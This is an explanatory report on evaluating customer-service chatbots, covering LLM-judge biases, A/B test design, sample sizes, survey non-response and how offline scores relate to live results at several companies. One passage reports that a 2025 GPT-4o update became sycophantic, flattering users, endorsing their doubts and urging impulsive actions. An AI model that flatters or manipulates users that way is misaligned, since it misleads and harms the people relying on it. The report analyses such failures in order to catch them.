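Judges seem to answer questions about the customer's experience better when the transcript shows the answer. Bogavelli and colleagues asked judges whether the agent repeated itself, lost track of earlier answers or gave too much detail for a phone call. The judges' weighted kappa with human linguists was 0.845 for progress and 0.823 for conciseness, about as high as the linguists' agreement with each other. But when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey that their test users had answered, it rated the agent much too generously on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, so it's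 better to ask people about their feelings.

### Length, position and the judge's own style

Gupta and colleagues list three known biases of LLM judges. They tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text that resembles their own. Each needs its own test:

- **Position** matters when a judge compares two replies. Show it every pair twice, with the order swapped, and count how often its choice changes. Grading one conversation at a time avoids the problem.
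- **Length** is easy to test with copies. Add polite filler to 100 replies without changing any fact, and see whether more of them pass or win. The padded refund reply that lost BLEU points for "good news" might gain points here.
- **Own style** requires a second judge from another company and some expert labels. Have both judges grade the same transcripts, then check whether either one's mistakes favour chatbots built on its own model family.

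The third bias is hard to detect from scores alone. In the finance part of *PersonaChatBench*, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played the client and judged the results, the six OpenAI models ranked in the top six places for meeting the client's needs. They also had the shortest conversations, so Deng and colleagues could not tell whether the judge favoured OpenAI models. In the customer-service part, with the same judge for most models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came first.

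A judge that has the same error rates for every chatbot narrows the gaps between their scores but keeps their order. Suppose it passes 90 percent of good conversations and 30 percent of bad ones. If chatbot A handles 80 percent of its conversations well and chatbot B 70 percent, their measured pass rates will be 78 and 72 percent. But if the judge has habits similar to B's and passes 60 percent of B's bad conversations, B's pass rate rises to 81 percent and B ranks above A.

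*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore recommends checking the judge against correct labels separately for each model it grades. With expert labels for a sample of each chatbot's conversations, a tester can correct the pass rates:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad conversations passed) / (share of good conversations passed − share of bad conversations passed)

For B, this gives (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 0.70. The correction is only as accurate as the labels, and if the judge passes good and bad conversations almost equally often, the denominator is so small that the result is useless.

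## How to run an A/B test of a customer-service chatbot

An A/B test randomly assigns real customers to the current chatbot or a new one, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including their patience and the difficulty of their problems. If their outcomes differ by more than chance allows, the chatbot is the reason. Simulated customers can't give the same assurance, because a test on a language model's responses is correct only by assumption (Persson, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*). On an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy, uncalibrated model responses recovered only 39 percent of the effect on people. Persson closed the gap by calibrating the responses, but that requires results from people.

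### The steps in order

1. Choose one main outcome before the test starts. A team that compares two identical chatbots on ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. For a refund chatbot, a good main outcome is satisfaction with the whole contact, or the share of customers who don't need to ask again within a week.

2. Set limits for harm, such as complaints, repeat contacts and wrong transactions, and decide what number will stop the test. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, tested an agent that answers questions about a referral programme at the company T-Tech. They required critical errors in fewer than 5 percent of the conversations that expert reviewers read. The reviewers, who didn't know which version they were reading, found them in 0.7 percent of 722, with a 95 percent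 interval of 0.3 to 1.6 percent. The upper end of the interval should be below the limit, because a low count in a small sample proves little.

3. Randomise by customer. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, a 2025 paper on software agents, randomised each conversation, so one user could meet both versions. This would be a serious flaw in customer service because people come back. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that 43 percent of support chats on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. If chatbot A gives a customer the wrong refund date and she returns to chatbot B, B starts with an annoyed customer. Deriving the version from the customer's account number keeps her in the same group every time.

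4. Fix the sample size and the duration, and run for whole weeks, because Monday's problems differ from Saturday's. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant is a common mistake. Ten looks at the growing data raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

5. Start with a small share of traffic, as Nubank does. This stage can expose a broken tool or a surge in handovers, but it is too small to measure satisfaction. When the share changes, the versions should be compared only within the same period. Otherwise a chatbot that had 1 percent of a quiet week and 50 percent of a week with a delivery strike would get the blame for the strike.

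6. Analyse everyone assigned, including customers who left after one message, demanded a person or hit a technical fault. The self-service rate of Nubank's product-explaining agent fell by 1.5 points, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary failures of requests to the language model. They were right to leave those failures in the result, since customers experienced them.

### How many ratings the test needs

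Three choices determine the sample size: the risk of a false alarm, the chance of missing a real difference, and the smallest difference worth detecting. For two percentages p₁ and p₂, the number of ratings per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which means a real difference of the chosen size will produce a significant result four times in five.

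Detecting a rise in CSAT (here, the share of satisfied respondents) from 70 to 73 percent requires 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.1971) / 0.0009, or about 3,550 ratings per version. If one customer in five answers the survey, each version needs about 17,750 contacts. Detecting a one-point rise would require about 32,600 ratings per version, and a five-point rise about 1,250.

One answer in five is optimistic. The table applies published response rates to the same 3,550 ratings.

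| Source of the response rate | Share of contacts rated | Contacts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 17,750 |
| Wang and colleagues, Taobao | 17% | 20,900 |
| *Generative AI in Action*, Taobao | 15% | 23,700 |
| Stoianov and colleagues, new agent | 8.8% | 40,300 |
| Hong and Potteiger, consumer goods | 6% | 59,200 |

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test of an assistant for Taobao's support staff, with about 390,000 ratings from 2.56 million chats. A shop with 2,000 contacts a day, split evenly, would need 18 days at the first rate and 59 at the last. It would need more ratings if many came from the same customers, because one customer's ratings tend to be similar. To account for this, Stoianov and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole customers, with all their conversations.

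Outcomes that don't depend on a survey need far fewer contacts. In the first of two live tests at Nubank, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (*Screen Before You Serve*, 2026) measured the self-service rate on 27,800 sessions but had only 2,000 answers to the tNPS survey. The interval was about 0.8 points either way for self-service and 3.9 for tNPS.

The second test replaced the model behind the bank's card-management agent. Self-service rose by 8.8 points and tNPS changed by −1.2, with an interval from −4.0 to +1.6. Alcobaça and colleagues conclude that the new model matched the old one on satisfaction, but the interval is also consistent with a loss of nearly four points. A company that would accept a small loss in satisfaction for more self-service should set a lower limit for the change in tNPS before the test, and launch only if the whole interval is above that limit.

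### When the chatbot chooses its customers

Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 contacts, 800 easy and 200 hard. It satisfies 80 percent of the customers with easy problems and 30 percent of those with hard ones. The company changes one rule so that the chatbot passes every hard contact to a person.

| | Handles everything | Passes on hard contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts the chatbot finishes | 1,000 | 800 |
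| Satisfied customers among them | 640 + 60 = 700 | 640 |
| The chatbot's own satisfaction score | 70% | 80% |
| Self-service rate | 100% | 80% |

The chatbot's score has risen by ten points, although it answers every easy question exactly as before. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot filters out some customers after the company assigns them.

Whether customers are better off depends on how well the human agents help those they take over from the chatbot. If the agents satisfy 60 percent of these customers, who have the hard problems, 760 of the 1,000 are satisfied, and the change was an improvement that required 200 human contacts. If long queues reduce that share to 25 percent, only 690 are satisfied, fewer than before. The chatbot's own score is 80 percent in both cases. The company should therefore ask about satisfaction after the whole contact is over and count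 every customer assigned to each version.

A better chatbot can raise satisfaction and self-service together. In Nubank's A/B tests of five agents, transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS) rose for all five and self-service rose for four. The card-delivery agent gained 37 points in tNPS and 29 in self-service.

### Customers who don't answer

Hong and Potteiger's language model, which estimated satisfaction from transcripts, also covered the customers who never answered the survey. Its average estimate was 3.62 out of 5 for the 537 rated contacts and 2.91 for the other 8,343. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) explains that the resulting error grows with the gap between the two groups and with the share who don't answer:

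error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Here the error is 0.94 × 0.71, or 0.67, so the average for all customers would be about 2.95. The estimates for customers who left no rating are less certain because they couldn't be checked.

An error of the same size in both groups cancels out when the company compares them. It doesn't cancel if the version a customer gets affects whether she answers the survey. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) treats this as a problem even in fully randomised tests. Suppose each version gets 10,000 contacts and satisfies 70 percent of customers. With version A, 20 percent of both satisfied and unsatisfied customers answer, so its score is 70 percent. Version B's conversations are longer, so some unhappy customers leave before the survey appears. If 20 percent of its satisfied customers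 and 15 percent of its unsatisfied ones answer, B gets 1,400 good ratings and 450 bad ones, a score of 76 percent.

The first check is to compare response rates. In the T-Tech test, customers rated 10.1 percent of conversations with the old rule-based bot and 8.8 percent of those with the new agent. With more than 17,500 conversations on each side, that gap is too large to be chance. Stoianov and colleagues report no significant difference in average satisfaction, which was 4.45 for the old bot and 4.38 for the new agent, but the customers who gave ratings in the two groups may not have been comparable.

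It also helps to calculate how small a difference among customers who don't answer the survey could erase a lead. If 20 percent of customers answer and version B leads by 3 points among them, the lead disappears if B's non-respondents are 0.75 points less satisfied than A's, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 × 0.75. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) develops a more formal check of this kind and tries it on a customer-satisfaction survey. To learn what non-respondents think, a company can phone a random sample from each group, or have people grade a random sample of all transcripts without knowing which version produced them.

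### Outcomes that arrive late

A customer who reads "by Friday" on Tuesday may rate the chat 5 and find out on Saturday that no money has arrived. Repeat contacts capture some of these failures, but the result depends on how long the company waits. Stoianov and colleagues used three windows:

| Customer came back within | Old bot | New agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −3.7 |
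| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −5.2 |
| 5 days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −2.9 |

The new agent did better at every point, but its lead shrank after the second day. Between 48 hours and five days, another 10.9 percent of its contacts were followed by a repeat contact, compared with 8.6 percent for the old bot. Part of the early gain probably came from customers who contacted support again later instead of within the first two days.

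The follow-up window should be longer than any wait the chatbot promises, so a refund due in three days needs a window of at least a week. Contacts on the last day of the test need the full window too, so a 14-day test with a seven-day window gives its final result after 21 days.

### The people behind the chatbot

Customers transferred from a chatbot to an employee have to wait for one, so staffing affects the result. If each version has its own support team, a better-staffed team can make its chatbot look better. Sharing one team avoids that, but *Operational Dosage* (2024) explains that when capacity is limited, one person's outcome depends on which version other people got, which biases the estimate.

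Suppose the old chatbot passes 40 of every 100 contacts to employees and the new one passes 20. In an evenly split test, employees receive 30 of every 100 contacts, and customers from both groups wait in the same queue. That queue is shorter than it would be with only the old chatbot, but longer than it would be after a full launch, when employees would receive only 20. Because both groups share the queue, comparing them would miss the benefit of shorter waits.

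An August 2024 experiment at Alibaba found that an AI agent can also affect customer ratings of chats it doesn't handle. The company randomised 647 support workers instead of customers. The treated workers supervised the agent on standard requests and handled all other chats themselves. Relative to the control group, customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on the chats suitable for AI but rose by 0.09 on the others, because workers with less to do switched away from those chats less often. The AI-suitable chats were only 5.8 percent of the total, and overall ratings did not change significantly. If Alibaba had randomised customers, the same workers would have served both groups, and both would have received the extra attention.

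Most companies should still randomise customers, keep one shared team and report waiting times for each group. If the queue matters a lot, a company can instead choose one version at random each day and give it to all customers.

### A support copilot at T-Tech

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues at T-Tech ran three tests, each randomised by customer. Their paper, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), describes a small language model that learned from recordings of what support employees clicked and wrote. At first it only suggested the next action, and an employee accepted or corrected it. A second model then learned from those decisions to score the suggestions. In the final version, the system carries out an important action, such as sending a message, only if the score is high enough, and otherwise hands control to an employee.

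The main outcome was the average time an employee spent on each customer. Conversations that the system completed alone counted as zero.

| Comparison version | Customers per group | Days | Seconds, comparison version | Seconds, new system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 15,500 | 7 | 227.4 | 139.2 | −39% |
| Rule-based chatbot, then employees | 77,000 | 32 | 124.7 | 104.7 | −16% |
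| Same system, but an employee confirms the last step | 17,000 | 7 | 187.7 | 150.1 | −20% |

For the last row, the paper gives −25 percent, but the published averages give −20 percent. The saving of 37.5 seconds is 25 percent of the new figure, so someone may have divided by that instead of the old figure. The first two rows show how much the result depends on the comparison version. A company that already has a rule-based chatbot would expect to save about 20 seconds per customer, as in the second test, not 88.

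In Borovkov and colleagues' test, the same employees served both groups under identical staffing, and the researchers checked that the groups had been similar beforehand. Trained evaluators scored 400 randomly chosen chats a day from 0 to 100 without knowing how each had been handled, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. But the researchers don't give those scores, and they report no customer satisfaction results from any of their tests. They also counted a conversation as automated if the customer stopped replying, so the 45 percent automation rate may include people who gave up.

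In offline tests, the model matched the employee's recorded action, including its details, only 65.5 percent of the time, yet the live system saved time with no measurable loss of quality. One reason is that the recorded action is often only one of several good ones, so a mismatch is not always an error. When annotators examined a sample of the suggestions that employees had rejected, they judged about 37 percent acceptable. The live system also passed uncertain steps to employees, which the offline score did not take into account. The accuracy score did indirectly reflect one weakness, since messages are harder to match exactly than clicks, and employees accepted only 51 percent of suggested messages, compared with 87 percent of suggested clicks.

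### A 14-day e-commerce test at ByteDance

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, trained a dialogue system for ByteDance's Douyin app to get customers' account details right while sounding natural. They ran a 14-day A/B test in each of two settings:

| Setting | Comparison version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | System that looks up the closest stored question and returns its answer | Satisfaction +1.12%, handovers to people −1.83% |
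| Sales calls | Scripted dialogue | Customers who completed a purchase or other action that day +16.53% |

Handovers fell while satisfaction rose, so the new system can't have scored better by handing over more of the difficult customers. But the satisfaction figure comes from a pop-up rating, and the paper gives no response rate, group sizes or confidence interval for customer service. If satisfaction started at 70 percent, detecting a rise of 1.12 points would take about 26,000 ratings per version. If the reported rise is instead a relative increase of 1.12 percent, or about 0.8 points, it would take about 53,000. ByteDance may well have had that many ratings, but the paper doesn't give enough information to check.

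The sales result is much larger, and it measures something else. The calls offered customers an interest-free coupon for a loan, and the company wanted them to act the same day. The sales result doesn't show whether customers were pleased to get the call or glad of the loan a month later.

The test also gives little evidence about whether BLEU would have led to the right choice of system. On stored customer-service conversations, the new system scored 38.5 and the seven competing systems scored between 35.3 and 37.9. The live test included none of those seven, and the paper gives no offline score for the question-lookup system that the new one replaced.

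### What an A/B test can't settle

Rare harms are the hardest to measure. If a chatbot sends a refund to the wrong account once in 10,000 contacts, a test with 17,750 contacts will contain about two cases on average, and none about 17 percent of the time. A company would need about 235,000 contacts per version to detect a doubling of that rate with 80 percent power. It is more practical to check every transaction against the rules before it goes through, and to investigate each failure individually.

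Trust can also change long after a test ends. A customer who gets two wrong dates may phone the next time they need help, months later. T-Tech's test lasted eight days, and monitoring continued for about five weeks after the launch. In the four complete weeks, average satisfaction was between 4.08 and 4.10, compared with 4.38 for the same agent in the test. Reviewers found errors in 12.1 percent of consultations, up from 9.3 percent. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers and the samples under review may have changed. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the agent, the customers or the season was responsible. Keeping 5 percent of customers on the old version for a few months would have helped to separate these causes.

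An A/B test that changes several things at once doesn't show which of them caused an improvement. T-Tech's agent raised the share of conversations closed without an employee from 63.3 to 80.8 percent, but it differed from the old bot in its model, instructions, documents and tools. Stoianov and colleagues could rule out one explanation, a tool that the old bot lacked. The new agent used it in only 2 percent of conversations, so it can directly account for at most 2 of the 17.5 points. Borovkov and colleagues' third test is more informative about causes because it changed only the employee's final confirmation.

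Comparing conversations grouped by what happened in them is a weaker method, because those groups form after the random assignment. Wang and colleagues found that ratings held up when Taobao's AI agent handed over a problem beyond its abilities, but fell by 0.93 points when it handed over a customer who was already frustrated. They compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start, which helps, but the frustrated customers may have been harder to please anyway. To test whether earlier handovers would prevent the drop in ratings, a company could randomly choose half its customers to be transferred to a person at the first sign of annoyance.

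## How to combine offline and online evaluation

An A/B test gives the best evidence on whether a new chatbot serves customers better, but a shop with 2,000 contacts a day has time for only six to twenty a year. Testing a new prompt on simulated customers takes minutes and gives less reliable results. Companies therefore test many versions offline and a few on customers. A sensible sequence has five stages, each of which can answer only some questions.

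### The five stages

| Stage | What it may decide | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline checks on stored and simulated conversations | To reject a version that breaks a firm rule or does clearly worse than the current one, and to choose which versions go further | That customers will like a version, or that a low BLEU makes it bad |
| 2. People read a sample | To stop a version for a fault that no check covers, and to correct the judge | How satisfied customers will be |
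| 3. A small live share, such as 1 percent | To stop a version that does harm or breaks down | That satisfaction has moved by a few points |
| 4. A/B test | Whether to launch, if the harm limits hold and no reviewer's objection stands | Why the result came out as it did |
| 5. Live failures become offline cases | What later versions must pass | Which of two versions is better, until both have run on the new cases |

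*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash took its support chatbot through most of this sequence. Human reviewers noticed that the chatbot misread data fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. The team turned the failed cases into simulated scenarios and calibrated a judge to detect such errors. Suspecting that raw logs were distracting the model, they replaced the logs with a structured summary and tried dozens of formats in simulation, where hallucinations fell by 90 percent. They then ran all their other checks, more than 50, to see whether anything else had got worse, and launched through an A/B test. The team says that the improvement carried over to live traffic but gives no live figure. It monitored live chats with the same evaluations, which measure errors, so we can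 conclude little about satisfaction.

The pass mark in stage 1 should depend on how harmful a failure would be. Warne and colleagues mention 99.9 percent for some situations and less for milder ones. Testing 200 simulated conversations can't confirm a rate that high, because when n conversations contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n, or 1.5 percent for 200. By the same rule, if reviewers read 60 transcripts and find no invented refund date, up to 5 percent of conversations may still contain one.

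Output can also meet a quality standard without helping users. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that wrote short explanations for its recommendations. The LLM judge agreed well with people and found few defects, but the team still ran a five-week A/B test comparing the explanations with none. Sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3 percent. A chatbot feature that passes every check could likewise make hardly any difference.

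Reviewers need the power to block a release even when its test results are good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The offline tests looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The model had become sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. No offline test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the A/B test did not track any outcome that would have revealed it. OpenAI now says it will block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B results are good.

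DoorDash used to rely on stage 3, releasing each change to about 1 percent of customers and having people read the transcripts. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) reports a live run of 175 conversations in seven hours. A run of that size has a 97 percent chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 2 percent of conversations, but a 16 percent chance for a fault that affects one in 1,000.

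A sample of that size can't reliably detect small differences. The chatbot escalated 44 percent of those live conversations and 46 percent of 302 simulated ones, and Gong and Bamba take the match as a sign that the simulation is representative. But with so few conversations, the simulated rate could be anywhere from 7 points below the live rate to 11 points above it. A match for one version also doesn't show whether the simulation would rank two versions correctly.

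Live failures are a natural source of new test cases in stage 5. Anthropic's guide for teams that build agents suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. But a test set made only of the current chatbot's failures is unfair to it. Suppose the current version handles 80 percent of contacts correctly, and the company collects 50 that it got wrong. It will fail most of them again on a second run, while a new version that is no better overall but fails with different customers will pass about 40. Adding randomly chosen contacts that the current version handled well fixes this.

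Employees can supply some of these cases while they work. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues had support agents flag policies that were missing from the system's knowledge base. The labels matched what the agents then did in 76.5 percent of cases when agents flagged the gap during the contact, and in 63.9 percent when they flagged it afterwards. With this and other feedback from live cases, the time to update the models fell from three months to weeks. Models trained on both old and new feedback also found relevant documents more accurately than models trained on new feedback alone, which is a reason to keep old cases in the set.

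### Checking an offline score against past releases

A company with records of its past releases can check whether an offline score deserves any weight. For each release, it needs the change in the offline score and the change in the live outcome, measured by an A/B test against the previous version. The table shows six made-up releases, with changes in points and ranks in brackets (1 is the largest rise).

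| Release | CSAT | BLEU | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 (1) | −1 (5) | +9 (1) |
| 2 | +1 (3) | +2 (2) | +3 (4) |
| 3 | 0 (4) | +1 (3) | +4 (3) |
| 4 | −2 (6) | +3 (1) | −5 (6) |
| 5 | +3 (2) | −2 (6) | +8 (2) |
| 6 | −1 (5) | 0 (4) | −1 (5) |

The squared differences from the CSAT ranks add up to 60 for BLEU and 2 for the judge, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × 60 / 210 = −0.71 for BLEU and 1 − 6 × 2 / 210 = 0.94 for the judge.

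If the company had used BLEU to decide what to launch, it would have launched releases 2, 3 and 4, which changed CSAT by +1, 0 and −2, a net loss of one point. Using the judge's pass rate, it would have launched releases 1, 2, 3 and 5, which raised CSAT by a total of 8 points.

Six releases is a small sample, but a judge unrelated to CSAT would reach a correlation of 0.94 or more only about one time in 120, so the judge's score is unlikely to be luck. A metric unrelated to CSAT would land at least as far from zero as BLEU's −0.71, in either direction, about one time in seven. The company has no reason to consult BLEU when it decides what to launch, but BLEU's negative correlation is too weak as evidence to justify preferring versions whose BLEU has fallen.

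If the company switched judge models between releases 3 and 4, part of the change in pass rate comes from the switch. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that versions of a judge model were not interchangeable, and that a different judge came first on each of three datasets. It is safer to save the conversations from every release and regrade them all with one judge.

Leaving out the failures is just as bad. Some vendors sell LLM judges that predict which of two web page designs will win an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of such tests consist mostly of wins for the new design, so a judge that always prefers the changed page looks 75 to 85 percent accurate. In the table above, always predicting a rise would be right for three releases out of six, but it would look right every time to a company that recorded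 only its successful launches.

### Allowing for uncertainty, and an audit at Meta

Spearman's rho ranks a CSAT change of +1 above 0, although few A/B tests can tell the two apart. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, use a stricter comparison at Meta. An offline score predicts a rise only if its whole confidence interval is above zero, and a fall only if the whole interval is below. Otherwise it makes no prediction. They classify the live result the same way. Precision is the share of predictions that were right, and recall is the share of clear live changes that the score predicted.

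Suppose each CSAT figure above comes from 3,550 ratings per version, which gives a margin of about 2.1 points. Only releases 1 and 5 clearly changed CSAT. If the judge graded 400 conversations per version and passed about 80 percent, its margin is 5.5 points. Its only predictions are rises for releases 1 and 5, so its precision and recall are perfect, but they rest on just two correct predictions. BLEU, with a margin of 0.7, makes five predictions. Two are in the wrong direction (releases 1 and 5), and the other three are for releases where CSAT did not clearly change, so its F1 is 0.

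Li and colleagues applied this to a conversational assistant, using 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. Their raw offline score was a classifier's estimate of how likely users were to return within six hours. Using a formula fitted to earlier experiments, they combined this score with three other features, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower tier than the old one. They then tested the formula, unchanged, on 113 comparisons from the next eight experiments. The live result clearly changed in 68 of these comparisons.

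| | Raw score | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 72 | 75 |
| Right | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| F1 (%) | 34.3 | 81.1 |

All 31 predictions in the wrong direction came from comparisons between models of different tiers. When both models were of the same tier, the raw score had an F1 of 63.0 percent and the formula 66.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing between two prompts for one model is usually a same-tier comparison, so most day-to-day decisions get the weaker predictions. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the formula had an F1 of 72.4 percent, while five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, some of them model-based judges, ranged from 0 to 46.7 percent.

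The study is unusually careful, since every offline score existed before its experiment began. But Li and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the results, and they could audit only experiments that took place, so the data would omit any good version that poor offline scores kept out of testing. They use the formula to decide which versions to test, never which to launch. A support team also couldn't use the same outcome measure unchanged, because customers who return within six hours often do so with the same unsolved problem.

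They also tested how to spend a fixed scoring budget. Continuing 250 well-chosen conversations for three simulated turns predicted live results slightly better than scoring 5,000 single replies (79.8 against 77.6 percent), at a fifth of the scoring cost. Results from a broader set of experiments were too uncertain to confirm that extra turns help, so a team might try both methods on its own releases.

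### Nubank's eleven versions

The most detailed claim that offline scores predict customer satisfaction comes from Gupta and colleagues at Nubank. They tested eleven versions of the card-delivery agent, V0 to V10, on customers. V0 could only search help pages and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions gained a step-by-step routine, tools for tracking a card, a way to detect frustrated customers and transfer them early, and the ability to order a replacement card. LLM judges graded every version, and the team plotted the change in average failure rate since V0 against the change in tNPS.

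Versions with lower failure rates had higher tNPS. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and gained the most tNPS, 37 points. V6 barely improved offline and gained almost no tNPS live. The self-service rate followed the same pattern and ended 29 points higher. Because tNPS and self-service both rose, the tNPS gain can't have come just from passing difficult customers to people.

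The results are encouraging, but "reliably predicts production impact", as the paper puts it, is too strong. Gupta and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. Ten changes from one baseline is a small sample, and a few versions at the two ends of the plot can make the correlation look strong. Later versions also had more abilities. An agent that can order a replacement card will fail fewer offline checks and please more customers, so the correlation partly reflects how much the agent could do. It is weaker evidence that the judges could distinguish two versions with the same tools.

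The team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before launch. This was sensible, but it means nobody knows how customers would have rated those versions. Releasing one or two harmless, low-scoring versions to 1 percent of customers would have tested the claim better.

An individual score could be misleading even when the average was right. When Nubank moved the agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it failed less often on every check except conciseness, where it did worse. Its live results were still better, so a team that required every score to stay the same or improve would have rejected the better version.

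Nubank used the same method for four other agents. The table lists all five agents by tNPS gain. Its second column is each agent's tNPS minus that of the bank's human experts.

| Agent | Gap to human experts | Self-service change | tNPS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | −23.6 | +2.9 | +40 |
| Card management | −1.1 | +4.8 | +38.3 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +29 | +37 |
| Product explainer | −6.2 | −1.5 | +12.3 |
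| Credit limit | −7.1 | +7.5 | +4.5 |

Offline failures fell and tNPS rose for all five agents, so the offline results predicted the direction of the tNPS change every time, but not its size. The debt agent's failures fell by only 3.5 points, while its tNPS rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures to use the customer's account details fell by about 15 points and its failures of empathy by 11, but its tNPS rose by only 4.5. A ten-point gain on one agent's judge is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same gain on another's. The product explainer's self-service rate fell although its offline scores improved. Nubank attributes the fall to failed model requests, which simulated conversations may well not include.

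A later talk, *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026), also reports a high correlation without giving a figure, this time between quality in simulated and live conversations. The same kind of judge grades both sets, so the correlation suggests that the simulated conversations are realistic but doesn't test whether the judge agrees with customers. Rajpal also runs Snowglobe, the company that supplies the simulator. Still, the talk gives a good example of how to use simulation. Nubank saved about six weeks of live experiments by screening 12 variants based on open-source models in parallel in simulation. It then put the chosen models into A/B tests, which were still running at the time of the talk.

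### OlaBench and OlaMind

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports offline and live results for the same customer-service system at ByteDance. The offline test, OlaBench, is built from the company's own service conversations and scores dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool calls, risky statements, hallucination and speed. OlaMind, a model the team trained with those goals in mind, scored 83.64 on OlaBench, against 70.84 for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.58 for GPT-5.2, both since superseded. In live A/B tests, the share of contacts that customers marked as resolved rose by an average of 23.67 percent, and transfers to human agents fell by 6.6 percent.

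The offline test compared OlaMind with general models from other companies, while the live test compared it with the language-model system that ByteDance already had in production. The paper reports no OlaBench score for that production system and no live result for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. OlaMind's 13-point offline lead over the general models therefore can't explain the live gain and isn't confirmed by it.

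Two versions of OlaMind appear in both the offline and online evaluations. Cold-Start was trained on example conversations. Stage-2 had that kind of training plus reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score highly.

| | Cold-Start | Stage-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OlaBench score, by underlying model | 65.3 / 66.9 / 71.1 | 76.1 / 78.7 / 83.6 |
| Resolved contacts, community support | +11.79% | +28.92% |
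| Resolved contacts, livestream | +8.10% | +18.42% |
| Transfers to people, community support | −2.55% | −6.08% |
| Transfers to people, livestream | −1.88% | −7.12% |

The live figures are changes relative to the production system. Stage-2 beat Cold-Start offline on all three underlying models and did better live in both settings. The offline and live rankings agree, but with only two versions to rank, they would agree by chance half the time.

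OlaBench also favours OlaMind for reasons that have nothing to do with customers. The best OlaMind is built on the same model that judged dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool calls. OlaMind was also trained to score well with the kinds of judges the benchmark uses, while GPT-5.2 was not. To address this, Gao and colleagues compared the judges with people. On 200 cases, the judges' scores correlated with the experts' at a rho of 0.87 to 0.91, and human raters preferred Stage-2 to Cold-Start. These checks make it believable that Stage-2 is the better OlaMind, but they don't remove the benchmark's bias towards OlaMind over outside models.

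Offline error rates aren't forecasts of live ones. Stage-2 made a risky statement in 8.7 percent of OlaBench's risk cases and hallucinated in 19.7 percent of its hallucination cases. After launch, daily human checks found rates below 0.05 percent for risky statements and below 10 percent for hallucinations. OlaBench takes those cases from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they are much more likely to trigger errors than ordinary conversations.

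### What to do when the scores disagree

The table assumes that BLEU, call F1 and the judge compare a new version with the current one. It also assumes that the live result is the main outcome of an A/B test that counts every customer assigned to either version, including those the chatbot hands over.

| BLEU | Call F1 | Judge | Live result | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | up | up | The version is better | Launch |
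| down | flat or up | up | up | Good replies in different words from the employees' | Launch, and stop using BLEU for changes of this kind |
| up | flat | flat | down | Closer imitation of employees, with no more problems solved | Keep the old version |
| flat | down | up | up | The reference lists only one of several good sequences of calls, or the chatbot grants requests it should refuse | Check every call that changed data, and launch only if the policy allowed them |
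| any | up | up | flat | The gain is small or concerns rare requests, or the test was too short | Look at the interval, and launch if the version is also cheaper or safer |
| any | up | up | down | Customers meet something the offline test leaves out, such as a long wait | Keep the old version and add low-rated contacts to the test |
| flat | flat | down | up | The judge applies a poor rule, or customers like something the company can't allow | Have experts label a sample, and launch only if they overrule the judge |
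| down | flat | flat | none yet | New wording, or a broken template | Read 50 replies before deciding |
| down | down | down | none yet | Something broke | Reject it before customers see it |

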